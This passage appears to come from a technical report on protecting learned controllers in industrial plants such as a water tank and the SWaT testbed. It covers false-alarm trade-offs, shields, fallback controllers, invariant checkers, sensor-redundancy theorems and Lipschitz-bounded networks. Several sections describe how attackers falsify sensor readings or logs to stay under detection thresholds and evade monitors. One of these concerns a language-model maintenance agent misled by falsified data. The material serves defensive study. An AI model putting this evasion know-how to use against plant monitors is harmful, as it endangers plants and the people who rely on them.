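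### Undetected harm against time between false alarms

Detection rates like those for SWaT come from recorded attacks that were not designed around the threshold, but an attacker who knows the threshold can adjust to it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, therefore assume an attacker who knows the plant model, the test and the threshold, and never causes an alarm. Every checker's detection rate is then zero, so they instead measure how much harm the attacker does.

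The metric plots the average time between false alarms on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, how far an undetected attacker could move a safety-critical quantity, such as a tank level, per unit of time. Engineers calculate the time between false alarms by running the plant without attacks and dividing the running time by the number of false alarms. Repeating both measurements for many thresholds gives a curve. The better of two checkers is the one that permits less movement for the same time between false alarms. Logs from a working plant give the most reliable horizontal values, and simulation gives the most reliable vertical ones, because a full attack on real equipment might destroy it.

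Urbina and colleagues tried the metric on a SWaT tank that resembles the example tank, with its high-level mark at 800 mm and overflow at 1,100 mm. They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With single-step tests, the tank overflowed unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. A cumulative-sum test prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, which they considered tolerable. That rate is more than eight false alarms a day from one tank, and 23 rules with the same setting would give nearly 200. The 170-minute figure is also rough, because eight hours of normal operation contain only about three alarms at that rate.

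At the acidity stage of the same plant, a linear model with a cumulative-sum test caught the first two attacks the team tried, but it failed to keep the pH above 5 against an adaptive attacker who knew the test. Water below that pH damages membranes and pipes. With a more detailed nonlinear model, the pH stayed above 5 for over five minutes, compared with less than three with the linear one.

Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, made a similar comparison on a laboratory rig with two small heaters, held at about 40 °C. They set two detectors to the same theoretical false-alarm rate. A hidden attack raised a heater's temperature by about 18 °C under the detector that judged each moment separately, and by 3.6 °C under the one that averaged over time. The difference is in the same direction as in the SWaT results,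 but both thresholds would give a false alarm every 20 seconds, which no control room would accept. The thresholds also assumed that the noise followed a bell curve, so the real false-alarm rates may have differed.

The controller affects the result too. When Umsonst and Sandberg used a controller that also acts on accumulated error, the temperature rose by 14 °C under the averaging detector, although the detector did raise alarms. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues found that such a controller corrected the effects of a hidden attack on the actuators, while a purely proportional one left the frequency off target. A plant that replaces its old controller with a neural network therefore needs a new curve, even if the rule and its tolerance stay the same.

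### Alerting an operator or limiting the action

An alarm alone does not limit harm, because the valve stays where the network put it. Urbina and colleagues list the response to alarms among the biggest open problems in the field and suggest judging an automatic response by the harm it does when the alarm is false. Any response has to keep the plant safe whether the alarm is true or false.

The mildest response is to alert an operator, who can check other instruments and may realise that maintenance work set off the alarm. Whether this is enough depends on how much time is left. In the simulated reactor, an operator has hours. In the tank, a drift of 2 mm per step triggers an alarm after 70 seconds, when most of the margin remains, but if the network has fully opened the valve, the operator has three minutes to notice the alarm, decide whether to believe it and act.

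The checker can gain time by clipping the network's action. If it confines the inflow to between 1.5 and 2.5 litres per second after an alarm, the level rises by at most 2.5 mm per step and takes at least 20 minutes to get from 800 mm to the rim. This works however wrong the level reading is, because the limits do not depend on it. A limit that applied only once the reading passed 1,000 mm would never take effect if a false reading stayed below that level.

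Clipping can empty the tank when the alarm is false. If demand rises to 3 litres per second, the network could normally keep up, but with the inflow capped at 2.5 litres per second, the water level drops 2.5 mm per step and the tank is empty in 53 minutes. An engineer choosing the limits has to weigh the risk of a spill against the risk of a dry tank, and somebody has to investigate the alarm before either occurs.

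### Replacing the action: shields

A shield substitutes a safe action for a dangerous one. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a shield made up of a detector and a second learned controller. At each step, the detector classifies the current state as safe or unsafe, and the second controller replaces the original if the state is unsafe. The shield doesn't need access to the original network's weights or equations for the system it controls.

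The team simulated runs of the original controller, starting some with a small disturbance that led it to break a safety condition. They trained the detector on states from the safe and unsafe runs. They then trained the second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching states that the detector classified as safe and for staying clear of the safety limits. They did not reward speed or low energy use, since the original controller still handles normal operation.

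One study tested a shield on 20 controllers for simulated walking robots, vehicles and aircraft. The shield prevented between 82.6 and 100 per cent of the violations that would otherwise have followed, and its average effect on performance was about 6 per cent. The study then repeated the search for dangerous disturbances against the shielded controllers. For the humanoid robot, this second search found only 23 per cent fewer unsafe states, although the shield had prevented 92 per cent of the original violations. A shield that stops most known attacks may therefore miss many others.

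Xiong and colleagues do not guarantee that the shield will save the system. No action can save it from some states, as when a robot is already falling, and the detector has learned only from disturbances that the search found. The disturbances in these experiments moved the simulated machine itself, as a bump in the ground would, so the detector and the second controller both received the true state. If a sensor in a process plant gave a false reading, both would receive that false reading. The results are evidence that a shield can rescue a system from a bad state, but they do not show whether it can do so when sensor readings are false.

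A shield for the tank can avoid this problem by ignoring the measured level. After an alarm, it sets the inflow equal to the metered outflow, whatever the network requests. The level then stays roughly constant, drifting by 36 mm an hour if the outlet meter is wrong by 1 per cent. That leaves several hours for a repair, provided the alarm came while the true level was still reasonable and the attacker has not also falsified the outlet meter's readings.

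### Handing over to a fallback controller

A fallback controller takes over the valve until somebody returns control to the network. The obvious candidate is the tank's old on/off controller, which switches at 750 and 850 mm. If the reading is wrong by no more than 20 mm, this controller brings the true level to between about 720 and 885 mm and keeps it there, so the network's behaviour near 1,000 mm no longer matters.

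The checker must switch to the on/off controller at a reading of 1,065 mm or less, because the reading may be 20 mm too low and the level can rise another 15 mm at full inflow before the next reading. Engineers should set the threshold lower still if the valve is slow. This trigger is a simple level limit and needs no mass balance, but it works only if the reading is no more than 20 mm too low. If the reading has drifted 300 mm below the true level, the on/off controller receives the same false value as the network and also floods the tank.

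When a sensor reading is suspect, replacing the reading works better than replacing the controller. Cárdenas and colleagues fed the reactor's controllers an estimate from the plant model whenever a sensor's cumulative sum passed its threshold. In a run where the attacker halved the pressure reading, the estimate replaced the reading at hour 10.7 and the pressure stayed safe. Without the estimate, the pressure reached 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2.

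They also tested the effect of false alarms by cutting the thresholds to a tenth and running the plant 1,000 times without attacks. The highest pressure after a false alarm was 2,794 kPa in their table (2,779 in the text), compared with 2,757 kPa in runs without one. This reactor follows its linear model unusually closely, and they recommend the method only as a stopgap until a person responds. In the tank, an estimate calculated from the flows would also carry over any error that had built up before the alarm, which could be 61 mm after a slow drift.

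False alarms reduce the time the network can run if each alarm hands control to a fallback controller. With 20 false alarms a day and an hour of fallback control after each, the network would run for about four hours in 24. Returning control to the network automatically could shorten these interruptions, but if the network caused the problem, the plant may swing back and forth between the two controllers. Requiring a person to restore the network is safer, even though it means setting a higher alarm threshold to reduce false alarms.

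Some plants can fall back only on manual control. At Yokkaichi, stopping the AI means setting two valves by hand, which may be hard to sustain. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure, which the article takes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, concerns manual operation in general, not the loss of a learned controller.

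### When stopping is the dangerous choice

When in doubt, many machines can safely stop, but stopping is not always safe in a process plant. Closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but customers go on drawing water and the tank is empty after 13 minutes 20 seconds. If the tank supplies a hospital or fire hydrants, that is worse than an overflow, and a water main that loses pressure can draw in contaminated water from the ground. A reactor that produces its own heat may need its cooling pumps most when everything else has stopped. In a power grid, disconnecting equipment to protect it can overload the equipment still connected.

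Automatic shutdown also gives an attacker an easier way to do harm. Flooding the tank requires staying below the threshold for 100 minutes, but an attacker can cut off the water by breaking one rule once. Engineers should reserve shutdown for conditions where continuing is clearly worse, and trigger it from an instrument that neither the network nor its checker uses, such as a float switch near the rim. Where stopping is harmful, it is better to move the plant to a reduced state that it can hold for hours, such as matching the tank's inflow to its outflow.

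### What the joint guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC (the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies) and their partners covers most of these choices in general terms. Under this guidance, operators of critical infrastructure should define thresholds for safe behaviour and further thresholds for returning a plant to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet safety requirements. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control. The AI should fail without disrupting critical operations, and safety and incident response procedures should cover how to bypass or replace it.

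The guidance recommends limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also suggests using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to create points at which a person steps in where AI is changing control logic. This is easy to follow when an AI suggests targets to an operator, but harder for the tank's network, which makes 8,640 decisions a day. A person can realistically approve the limits and the return to service, but not each valve movement.

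CISA and ASD's ACSC also list false alarms as a hazard, because they distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime. The agencies tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. A detector like the one Kong and Youssef tested might therefore advise an operator, but should not trigger a handover. The guidance is voluntary and sets no figures for false alarms, detection delay or time to respond.

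In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents go wrong. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are for AI agents in general, so a plant's engineers still have to work out how many minutes an operator has to respond and which state the plant can safely hold.

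## How invariant checkers fail when readings are falsified or rules are missing

A good threshold and a well-planned response do not help if the checker detects no broken rule during an attack. There may be no rule against the harmful combination of readings and actions, or the checker may test the rule on a falsified value. The controller may also take an ordinary action, such as opening a valve when the level reads low, that is harmful only because the true level is high. Writing more rules closes gaps in coverage but does little when the readings are false. In that case, the checker needs at least one measurement that the attacker cannot alter.

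### Combinations that no rule covers

Most tests of invariants use attacks designed by the rule writers or their colleagues. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes a harder test, in which outside teams attacked SWaT in two contests while hand-derived rules ran in its PLCs. The teams received technical details of the plant a month ahead, along with published papers on its defences. The rules caught 10 of 18 attacks in 2016 and 21 of 31 in 2017.

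Six of the eight attacks missed in 2016 did not disturb the water process during the observation period, and some of them only blanked an operator's screen. The rules did not cover the other two. One team opened a filter-cleaning valve when no cleaning was under way, and the rules left out the cleaning cycle. Another team started a second dosing pump while the first was running, and no rule covered water chemistry.

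In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) mined only two kinds of rule from SWaT's logs: a running pump or open valve passes its usual flow, and a tank's level changes with the metered flows. They counted an attack as detected if more than 1 per cent of its records broke a rule. Five rules detected 12 of the 35 recorded attacks, and nine detected 20. They also cite an audit in which mined invariants flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks.

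These figures are worse than the 33 of 36 that Feng and colleagues achieved with 17,737 rules and a more lenient test. They are probably the better guide for a plant with a learned controller, though, because they depend mostly on the physics of pipes and tanks and less on the behaviour of the old control program. However, the "usual flow" rule suits equipment that is either on or off, so a network that throttles a valve needs a rule relating the flow to how far the valve is open.

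Such rules also need meters. Nijsse and colleagues tried their program on logs from a test plant with a boiler and steam turbine. It found no flow rules and only three weak balances, and the resulting check accepted everything. They conclude that the approach applies only to hydraulic processes and others that conserve mass.

In the example tank, a missing outlet meter would have a similar effect. Suppose the mass-balance rule assumes that customers draw 2 litres per second, an attacker freezes the level reading at 800 mm, and demand then rises to 3 litres per second. The network leaves the inflow at 2 litres per second. The frozen reading satisfies the rule, which predicts no change in level, while the tank loses 5 mm per step and empties in 26 minutes 40 seconds. With an outlet meter, the rule would predict a 5 mm drop, and the frozen reading would violate the rule at the first step.

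### Altered records and mined rules

Mined rules cover only what the plant did while it was being logged. Maiti, Yoong and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, examined how much an attacker could gain from this. They used five sets of SWaT logs recorded between December 2015 and June 2020. The logs cover 21 days, but more than 90% of the roughly 1.5 million records come from a single 12-day set. They assumed an attacker who could read the logs but had no access to the checker. The team edited recorded data, without touching the plant, and ran it through a checker mined in the way that Feng and colleagues describe.

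On the unedited log, the checker flagged 0.1 per cent of normal records and missed 5.6 per cent of attack records. The team then tested it on five classes of altered data.

| Components whose records changed | Altered records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A pump and its backup in one stage | all | 99.4% of normal records flagged |
| A pump and a valve in different stages | 306 | 303 passed as normal |
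| Level readings of two tanks | 1,000 | 987 passed as normal |
| A level and a flow reading in one stage | 1,001 | 988 passed as normal |
| A chemical sensor and two pumps in different stages | 601 | 597 passed as normal |

The pump swap causes false alarms because either pump may run in normal operation, but the backup stood idle in four of the five data sets. A maintenance crew that switched to the backup for a day could presumably set off the same alarms without an attacker. The paper's summary gives the false-positive rate as "more than 60%", but its table gives 99.4 per cent. The lower figure instead matches the share of all alarms that were false, which is 62 per cent.

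The summary also says that false negatives rose by up to 20 per cent, whereas in the table the rate goes from 5.6 to 12.2 per cent. Neither figure is a good measure of the checker, because both depend on how many altered records the team added to the 34,096 attack records already in the log. The counts also indicate that the last three classes were added cumulatively. When the altered records are counted separately, almost all of those in the last four classes got past the checker, which is the worrying result for an engineer. One class is doubtful because the text describes its altered tank levels as normal, and a plant engineer agreed, but the table counts them as missed attacks. If the text is right, the checker was correct not to flag them.

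Maiti and colleagues then used the axiomatic method to build nine checkers from the plant's design, and report that these caught four of the five classes. According to their summary, the missed class involved components in different stages that the design does not link, so no rule included them together. Their results section instead names the pump swap as the class that raised no alarm, and in that case raising no alarm was correct.

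The team designed the altered data first and then derived checkers for the components it affected, which limits this result more than the inconsistency does. Design rules can evidently cover such combinations once somebody has thought of them, but it is unknown how many unforeseen combinations the nine checkers would catch.

### Rules that test a false value

Even with a complete set of rules, an invariant checker may miss an attack if its readings are false. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested the checker of Feng and colleagues against an attacker who could falsify every reading it received. The checker's recall, the share of attack data that it flagged, fell from 0.47 to 0.049. The false readings showed a plant at rest, which met no rule's condition, so no rule could be violated.

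Erba and Tippenhauer found that the mined checker also missed attackers who controlled only some of the PLCs, whether the falsified sensors repeated old readings or showed a constant value. These attackers should be easier to catch, because the remaining true readings contradict the false ones. Engineers can partly fix this weakness by adding an alarm for moments when unusually few rules have their conditions met, but the alarm would also go off whenever the plant really was idle or a new controller put it in an unfamiliar state.

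The source of a checker's readings can matter as much as its rules. The detection rates that Chen and colleagues reported depended on that source. In the 2017 contest, Adepu and Mathur ran the same rules inside the PLCs and on a separate computer fed by the historian, the server that stores the plant's past data. The copy on the separate computer caught 24 attacks, while the copy in the PLCs caught 21. The three extra attacks altered the historian's data, which the PLCs never receive.

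Neither copy of the rules detected the attack when a team cut the connection between a sensor and its PLC. The PLC kept the last value, and both copies went on testing it. These attacks lasted only a few seconds, and Adepu and Mathur expected longer ones to be detected. A rule that checks the age of each reading could detect the lost connection before the process drifts.

A second detector is not an independent safeguard if it reads the same data as the first. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) found on SWaT and WADI that falsified data can deceive rule checkers and a neural detector at the same time.

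### Ordinary actions in the wrong state

Adepu and Mathur also describe a case in which the controller responded correctly to a false reading. In SWaT, a pump supplies a later tank from the first one. The first tank's level reading stayed at 790 mm while the true level fell. When the later tank ran low, the PLC started the pump, since 790 mm would have been enough to supply it. When the true level reached about 150 mm, the first tank could no longer feed the pump, which ran dry and grew noisy.

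This action passes a rule that compares the pump's state with the level reading. A mass balance would expose the problem, because the level reading did not change while water was leaving. The flow meter showed the fault only when the tank was nearly dry.

A learned controller allows more such actions, because a network that can set any inflow has a wide range of normal behaviour. In the example tank, an inflow of 3 litres per second is a sensible response to a reading of 780 mm. If the true level is 1,090 mm, the same inflow brings the water to the rim in 20 seconds. A constant error in the reading does not break the mass balance, so no rule that uses only this reading and this valve can distinguish the two situations.

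A validator can make matters worse if it works out the correct decision from the same false data the agent uses. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this on a language-model agent that schedules engine maintenance. Falsified sensor data led to a harmful decision in 54 per cent of the cases where one was possible. The figure rose to 88 per cent when a validator held the agent to a fixed policy applied to the same data, because the agent had sometimes ordered an inspection, which happened to be safe, and the validator overruled it.

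### Fixed limits and limits on the rate of change

The same experiments compare two kinds of limit on the predicted remaining life of an engine. A fixed limit accepts any value within a range. A rate-based limit uses the engine's recent history and does not let the prediction rise, or fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. The figures below are for simulated jet engines and an attacker who knows the limits and stays within them.

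| What the attacker achieves | Fixed limits | Rate-based limits |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy engine appears to need immediate maintenance | 52.9% | 4.6% |
| A failing engine appears to need none | 15.1% | 0% |
| A healthy engine appears to need maintenance, after repeated small changes | 100% | 63.8% |

The rate-based limits sent 2.7 per cent of attack-free cases to a person, compared with 0.4 per cent for the fixed limits. On data from a real air compressor unit on the Porto metro, the rate-based limits cut the attacker's success rate from 99.8 to 10.4 per cent in the first kind of attack and from 50 to 18.3 per cent in the second.

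For the tank, a fixed limit accepts any reading from 0 to 1,100 mm, while a rate-based limit accepts a rise of at most 15 mm or a fall of at most 10 mm per step, which is the most the valve and the demand make possible.

Repeated small changes defeat the limit because each accepted value becomes the starting point for the next. A slow drift passes a mass balance for the same reason. Arunkumar and colleagues reduced the attacker's success rate from 63.8 to 48 per cent by resetting the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles. Inspecting every 50 cycles was too infrequent to help, and the attacker's success rate was 65.5 per cent. An attacker who wanted only to cause disruption could also force 96.1 per cent of decisions to be referred to a person. Better limits therefore reduce what a false reading can do, but a patient attacker still gets through unless the monitor has a reference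 that the attacker cannot alter.

### How many false readings a monitor can withstand

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves how much trustworthy measurement is enough. The setting is a learned controller with a monitor that hands control to a fallback controller when a safety-relevant quantity leaves its permitted range. Let x be the state of the plant, which follows a known linear model, and let the readings be

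y(k) = C x(k) + a(k),

where the matrix C describes what each sensor measures and a(k) is the falsification. The attacker can add any error to the readings of up to q sensors, always the same ones. The monitor knows q but not which sensors are false. A second matrix H picks out the quantity Hx that matters for safety.

A monitor that never interrupts a plant still within its permitted range can guarantee safety if and only if Hx can be determined from the remaining sensors after any 2q are removed. The theorem assumes noise-free readings and an instant handover.

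The number is 2q because the monitor has to choose between two explanations. Suppose the example tank has two level sensors, one reading 800 mm and the other 1,000 mm. Either the first is false and the level is 1,000 mm, or the second is false and the level is 800 mm. Each explanation needs only one false sensor, so no amount of computing can determine which is correct. The two sensors in doubt are the one the attacker falsified and the accurate one that the wrong explanation treats as false.

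If three sensors read 800, 1,000 and 1,000 mm and the attacker can falsify only one, the level must be 1,000 mm, because a level of 800 mm would require two false readings. The condition holds for q = 1 because removing any two of the three sensors still leaves one that measures the level. Five sensors are needed to withstand two false ones.

Flow meters do not count towards this total. They show how fast the level is changing but not what it is, so a tank with one level sensor and two flow meters cannot withstand a false level reading. They help only if somebody knows the level before the attack and can add up the flows since then.

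The doubling was already known from research on reconstructing a system's state when some readings are false. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states the condition as necessary and sufficient for exact reconstruction without noise. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) concludes that reconstruction is impossible once half or more of the sensors are false. Al-Eryani connects this condition to the fallback monitor and shows that the monitor needs only Hx, which may be much less than the full state. For example, if only one of a plant's tanks can flood a switch room, the levels of the others do not need to be recoverable.

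If either of a tank's two level sensors is falsified, the monitor can still prevent an overflow by acting on the higher reading, which is the worst level that the readings allow. But the attacker can then trigger the fallback at any time by making one sensor read high, and no monitor that relies on these sensors alone can avoid that without giving up safety. A false trigger does much less damage if the fallback matches the inflow to the outflow instead of closing the inlet.

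Because real sensors are noisy, the guarantee needs a margin. If each of the three level sensors is accurate to 5 mm, a falsified reading can be consistent with a correct sensor's reading for a level up to 10 mm from the truth. If a monitor acts on the worst possible level, its trigger must therefore be at least 10 mm above the highest level at which the network should stay in control. With a smaller gap, the monitor will sometimes interrupt a safe plant.

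### A trusted level switch

The count changes if the attacker cannot reach some of the sensors. Al-Eryani proves that if these trusted sensors alone are enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity, the monitor can withstand false readings from all the others at once. In a simulated network of six radio cells with two trusted counters, the monitor could withstand one false channel from users' phones. With a third trusted counter, it could withstand false readings on all six.

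For the tank, a float switch at 1,050 mm, wired straight to the inlet valve, is enough to prevent an overflow. The linear theorem does not strictly cover this case, because the switch gives a yes or no instead of a level, but the same reasoning applies. The monitor only has to detect whether the water has reached 1,050 mm. At full inflow the remaining 50 mm fills in 33 seconds, so the valve must close within that time. False readings from the network's level sensors then cannot cause a spill, although they could still cause the network to empty the tank. Preventing that takes another switch near the bottom.

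Al-Eryani wrote about mobile radio networks, so an engineer has to check each assumption against the plant:

- A linear model describes the example tank exactly, because its sides are straight. It describes a reactor only near its usual operating point.
- The argument that too few sensors make a monitor unsafe assumes that the controller can drive the plant into the hidden dangerous state. The tank's inlet valve can certainly do so. In a plant with few actuators some hidden states may be out of reach, and the plant is then safer than the theorem suggests.
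- The fallback must be stronger than the network and must act in time. Closing the valve stops the tank from filling, but a reactor that heats itself may already be beyond recovery.
- The false sensors must stay the same ones. This suits an attacker who has taken over one PLC but not one who moves between several. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) warns that the usual estimators fail if the set changes over time.

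The division into trusted and untrusted readings may transfer best from radio networks to industrial plants. In a radio network, phone users cannot write to counters inside the base station. In a plant, the wiring can enforce a similar division, provided nobody later connects the trusted switch to the control network.

### What the remedies cost

Adding sensors is the most direct remedy, but it helps only if an attacker has to falsify each one separately. If three level sensors all report through one PLC, an attacker who controls that PLC can falsify all three readings. Engineers should therefore count the devices and cables an attacker would have to take over. Separate paths require more hardware and calibration, and staff have to investigate more disagreements between readings. Few plants will do this for every tank, so they should start with the quantities whose limits are dangerous to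 cross.

A switch that trips at a dangerous level is cheaper than two more level sensors, but it may go unused for years and stick without anyone noticing, so staff have to test it regularly. A false trip also interrupts the supply.

Rules that connect several stages force the attacker to falsify more readings and keep them consistent. These rules require engineers who understand all the stages involved, and readings must travel between PLCs over a network that the attacker may also control. They also need wider tolerances because water takes time to flow between stages. Rules that span stages can still miss an attack, as the mined checker did when readings were partly falsified. A fair test is to falsify the readings of one PLC at a time and record which rules break.

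The checker can also run outside the control network. Adepu and Mathur describe a separate defence at SWaT that takes its data directly from the sensors. If an attacker alters readings on their way to the PLC or the historian, this system still receives the true values, and comparing them with the altered readings reveals the change. It needs its own cables, computer and maintenance, and it does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the sensor itself.

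## Training a neural network with a bounded Lipschitz constant

An invariant checker protects the tank only if it detects the false reading, whereas a Lipschitz constraint limits how far a false reading can move the valve even when it goes undetected. This limit depends on the network's weights, so engineers usually impose it during training.

### The Lipschitz constant and its units

Let f be the function that the network computes, from a list of readings x to an action f(x). Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

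‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The double bars measure the size of a difference, usually the Euclidean size: square the difference in each reading, add the squares and take the root. For a smooth function with one output, L is its steepest slope in any direction. Nobody has a practical way to calculate L exactly for large networks, so engineers work with a Lipschitz bound, a number proved to be at least as large as L. If the readings are wrong by at most ε, the falsification bound, the action moves by at most L × ε.

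For the example tank, L is in litres per second per millimetre, but networks usually train on rescaled numbers. Suppose that 100 mm of level and 5 litres per second of inflow each count as one unit. A bound of 1 then allows 5 litres per second per 100 mm, or 0.05 litres per second per millimetre, so a level reading that is off by 20 mm changes the inflow by at most 1 litre per second. If 50 mm counted as one unit instead, the same bound of 1 would allow twice as much change in inflow per millimetre, so the bound has no physical meaning unless the scaling is given with it.

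The limit applies at every level, including those near 1,000 mm that training rarely covered. It restricts how fast the action changes with the level, but the action can still be wrong. A network that outputs a flow rate of 2 litres per second at 800 mm could output 5 at every reading from 860 mm upwards and stay within the limit.

The bound makes a small number of tests conclusive. Suppose engineers give the network readings of 820, 840 and so on up to 1,100 mm, and its output never exceeds 1.5 litres per second. Every reading in between is within 10 mm of a tested one, so the output there is at most 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 litres per second. These 15 tests rule out an overflow from a reading that is wrong by up to 20 mm. Without the bound, the output between tested readings could be anything.

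### Why layer bounds multiply

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear activation function. If the first layer can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 3, and the second by a factor of at most 2, then two inputs a distance d apart are at most 3d apart after the first layer and 6d apart after the second. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof of the general case.

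A weight matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. The layer's added constants do not affect this bound, because they cancel when two outputs are subtracted. Most activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1 or less. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. The S-shaped sigmoid has a constant of 1/4, although Luo and colleagues found it given as 1 in earlier work. With such activation functions, the product of all the layers' spectral norms is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

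The product of the layers' norms can be much higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the layers may not all stretch in the same direction. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Each pair of weights has a norm of √2, so the product is 2, twice the true value. The product allows for both terms growing at once, but one of them is always zero.

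### Penalties during training

The simplest way to restrict the Lipschitz constant is to add a penalty to the error that training minimises. The penalty applies at each training example where the slope of the network's output differs from a target. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) notes that such penalties work well in practice but do not guarantee a bound on the slope for all inputs.

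In the tank, the penalty would act mainly around 800 mm, where most of the training data lie, and hardly at all near 1,000 mm. That may be enough to reduce oscillation, which was the main use of Lipschitz constraints in earlier work on humanoid robots, according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026). The penalty is not enough against an attacker, who can choose a reading that the training data never included.

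### Norm-one layers and GroupSort

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Each layer then has a norm of 1, so the product of the norms, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, is also 1. To get a different bound, engineers multiply the output by a fixed number. The bound holds for all inputs as long as the singular values are correct. Training programs usually estimate these values with a quick iterative method that can give slightly low results, so engineers should recompute them accurately for the finished network.

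With ReLU, this method leaves much of the permitted slope unused. Dividing both pairs of weights in the |x| network by √2 gives |x|/2, which is half as steep as the bound allows. Anil and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any activation function that, like ReLU, acts on each number separately, never falls as that number rises and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the weight matrices have norm at most 1, a network with such an activation function can have a slope of 1 almost everywhere only if it represents a straight line.

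ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so small changes to them are lost. The GroupSort activation function avoids this by dividing the numbers in a layer into groups and sorting each group. With groups of two and the larger number first, it turns (0, 3, 4, 2) into (3, 0, 4, 2). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so small changes pass through at full size.

GroupSort can produce |x| from two layers of norm 1:

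1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. GroupSort puts the larger number first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The second layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds them, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

The weight matrices should not shrink differences either, so Anil and colleagues keep all their singular values at 1, not just the largest. They do this with an iterative correction, running two or three rounds at each training step and 15 or more at the end. The accuracy of the bound depends on that final correction.

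### Wang and Manchester's direct parameterisation

The other way to avoid waste is to consider all the layers together. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, start from the known result that a network satisfies the bound if a certain large matrix built from all its weights has no negative eigenvalues. Checking this condition for a finished network means solving a semidefinite programme. Training under the condition is harder, because each weight update may violate it, and the methods that enforce it become slow at around 1,000 neurons.

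Wang and Manchester solve this by changing which numbers the training adjusts. To keep a number from going negative, one can write it as the square of another number and adjust that one freely. The matrix version of a square is a product PPᵀ, which never has a negative eigenvalue. They construct P so that the product has the layout the condition requires, and then calculate the network's weights from it. Every setting of the free numbers gives a network within the bound, so ordinary training methods work. Every network that meets the condition can also be written in this way.

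The result is equivalent to stacking what they call sandwich layers, each of which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1:

output = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B × input + b)

Here σ is the activation function, b is a vector of constants, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and the matrices A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, the identity matrix. To get |x|, we can let σ be ReLU, set b to zero and Ψ to the identity, and use the columns A = (1, 1)/√2 and B = (1, −1)/√2. The inner part gives (x, −x), ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and the outer part adds the two entries. This is the original ReLU network with the same weights, but the proved bound is now 1 instead of 2.

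The product of the layer norms can be much larger than the proved bound. It was 65.9 in a network that Wang and Manchester trained to fit a square wave with a proved bound of 1. They also searched for the steepest slope in each trained network. With a bound of 10, the steepest slope they found was 94 per cent of the bound in the sandwich network, 64.5 per cent in a network whose weight matrices had all their singular values at 1, and 47.9 per cent in a network using an approximation to such matrices that needs less computation.

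### Scaling up, and which methods guarantee a bound

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) proposes two methods for larger networks. Lip-Loop alternates between ordinary training and solving a semidefinite programme, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. RS-LMI replaces that programme with a separate test for each layer. The test checks how far the layer's weight matrix stretches randomly chosen directions, and training penalises any stretching beyond the limit.

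On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Lip-Loop reached a bound of 9.8 and RS-LMI reached 10.3, compared with 140.6 for ordinary training, and neither lost accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 image set, RS-LMI classified 83 per cent of pictures correctly with a bound of 13.6. RS-LMI used 0.24 GB of memory and took 18 minutes. An earlier method based on semidefinite programming classified 80 per cent correctly with a bound of 14.8, using 60 GB and 46 minutes. On the much larger ImageNet, the RS-LMI bound was about 65,000, which is too high to be useful for a controller.

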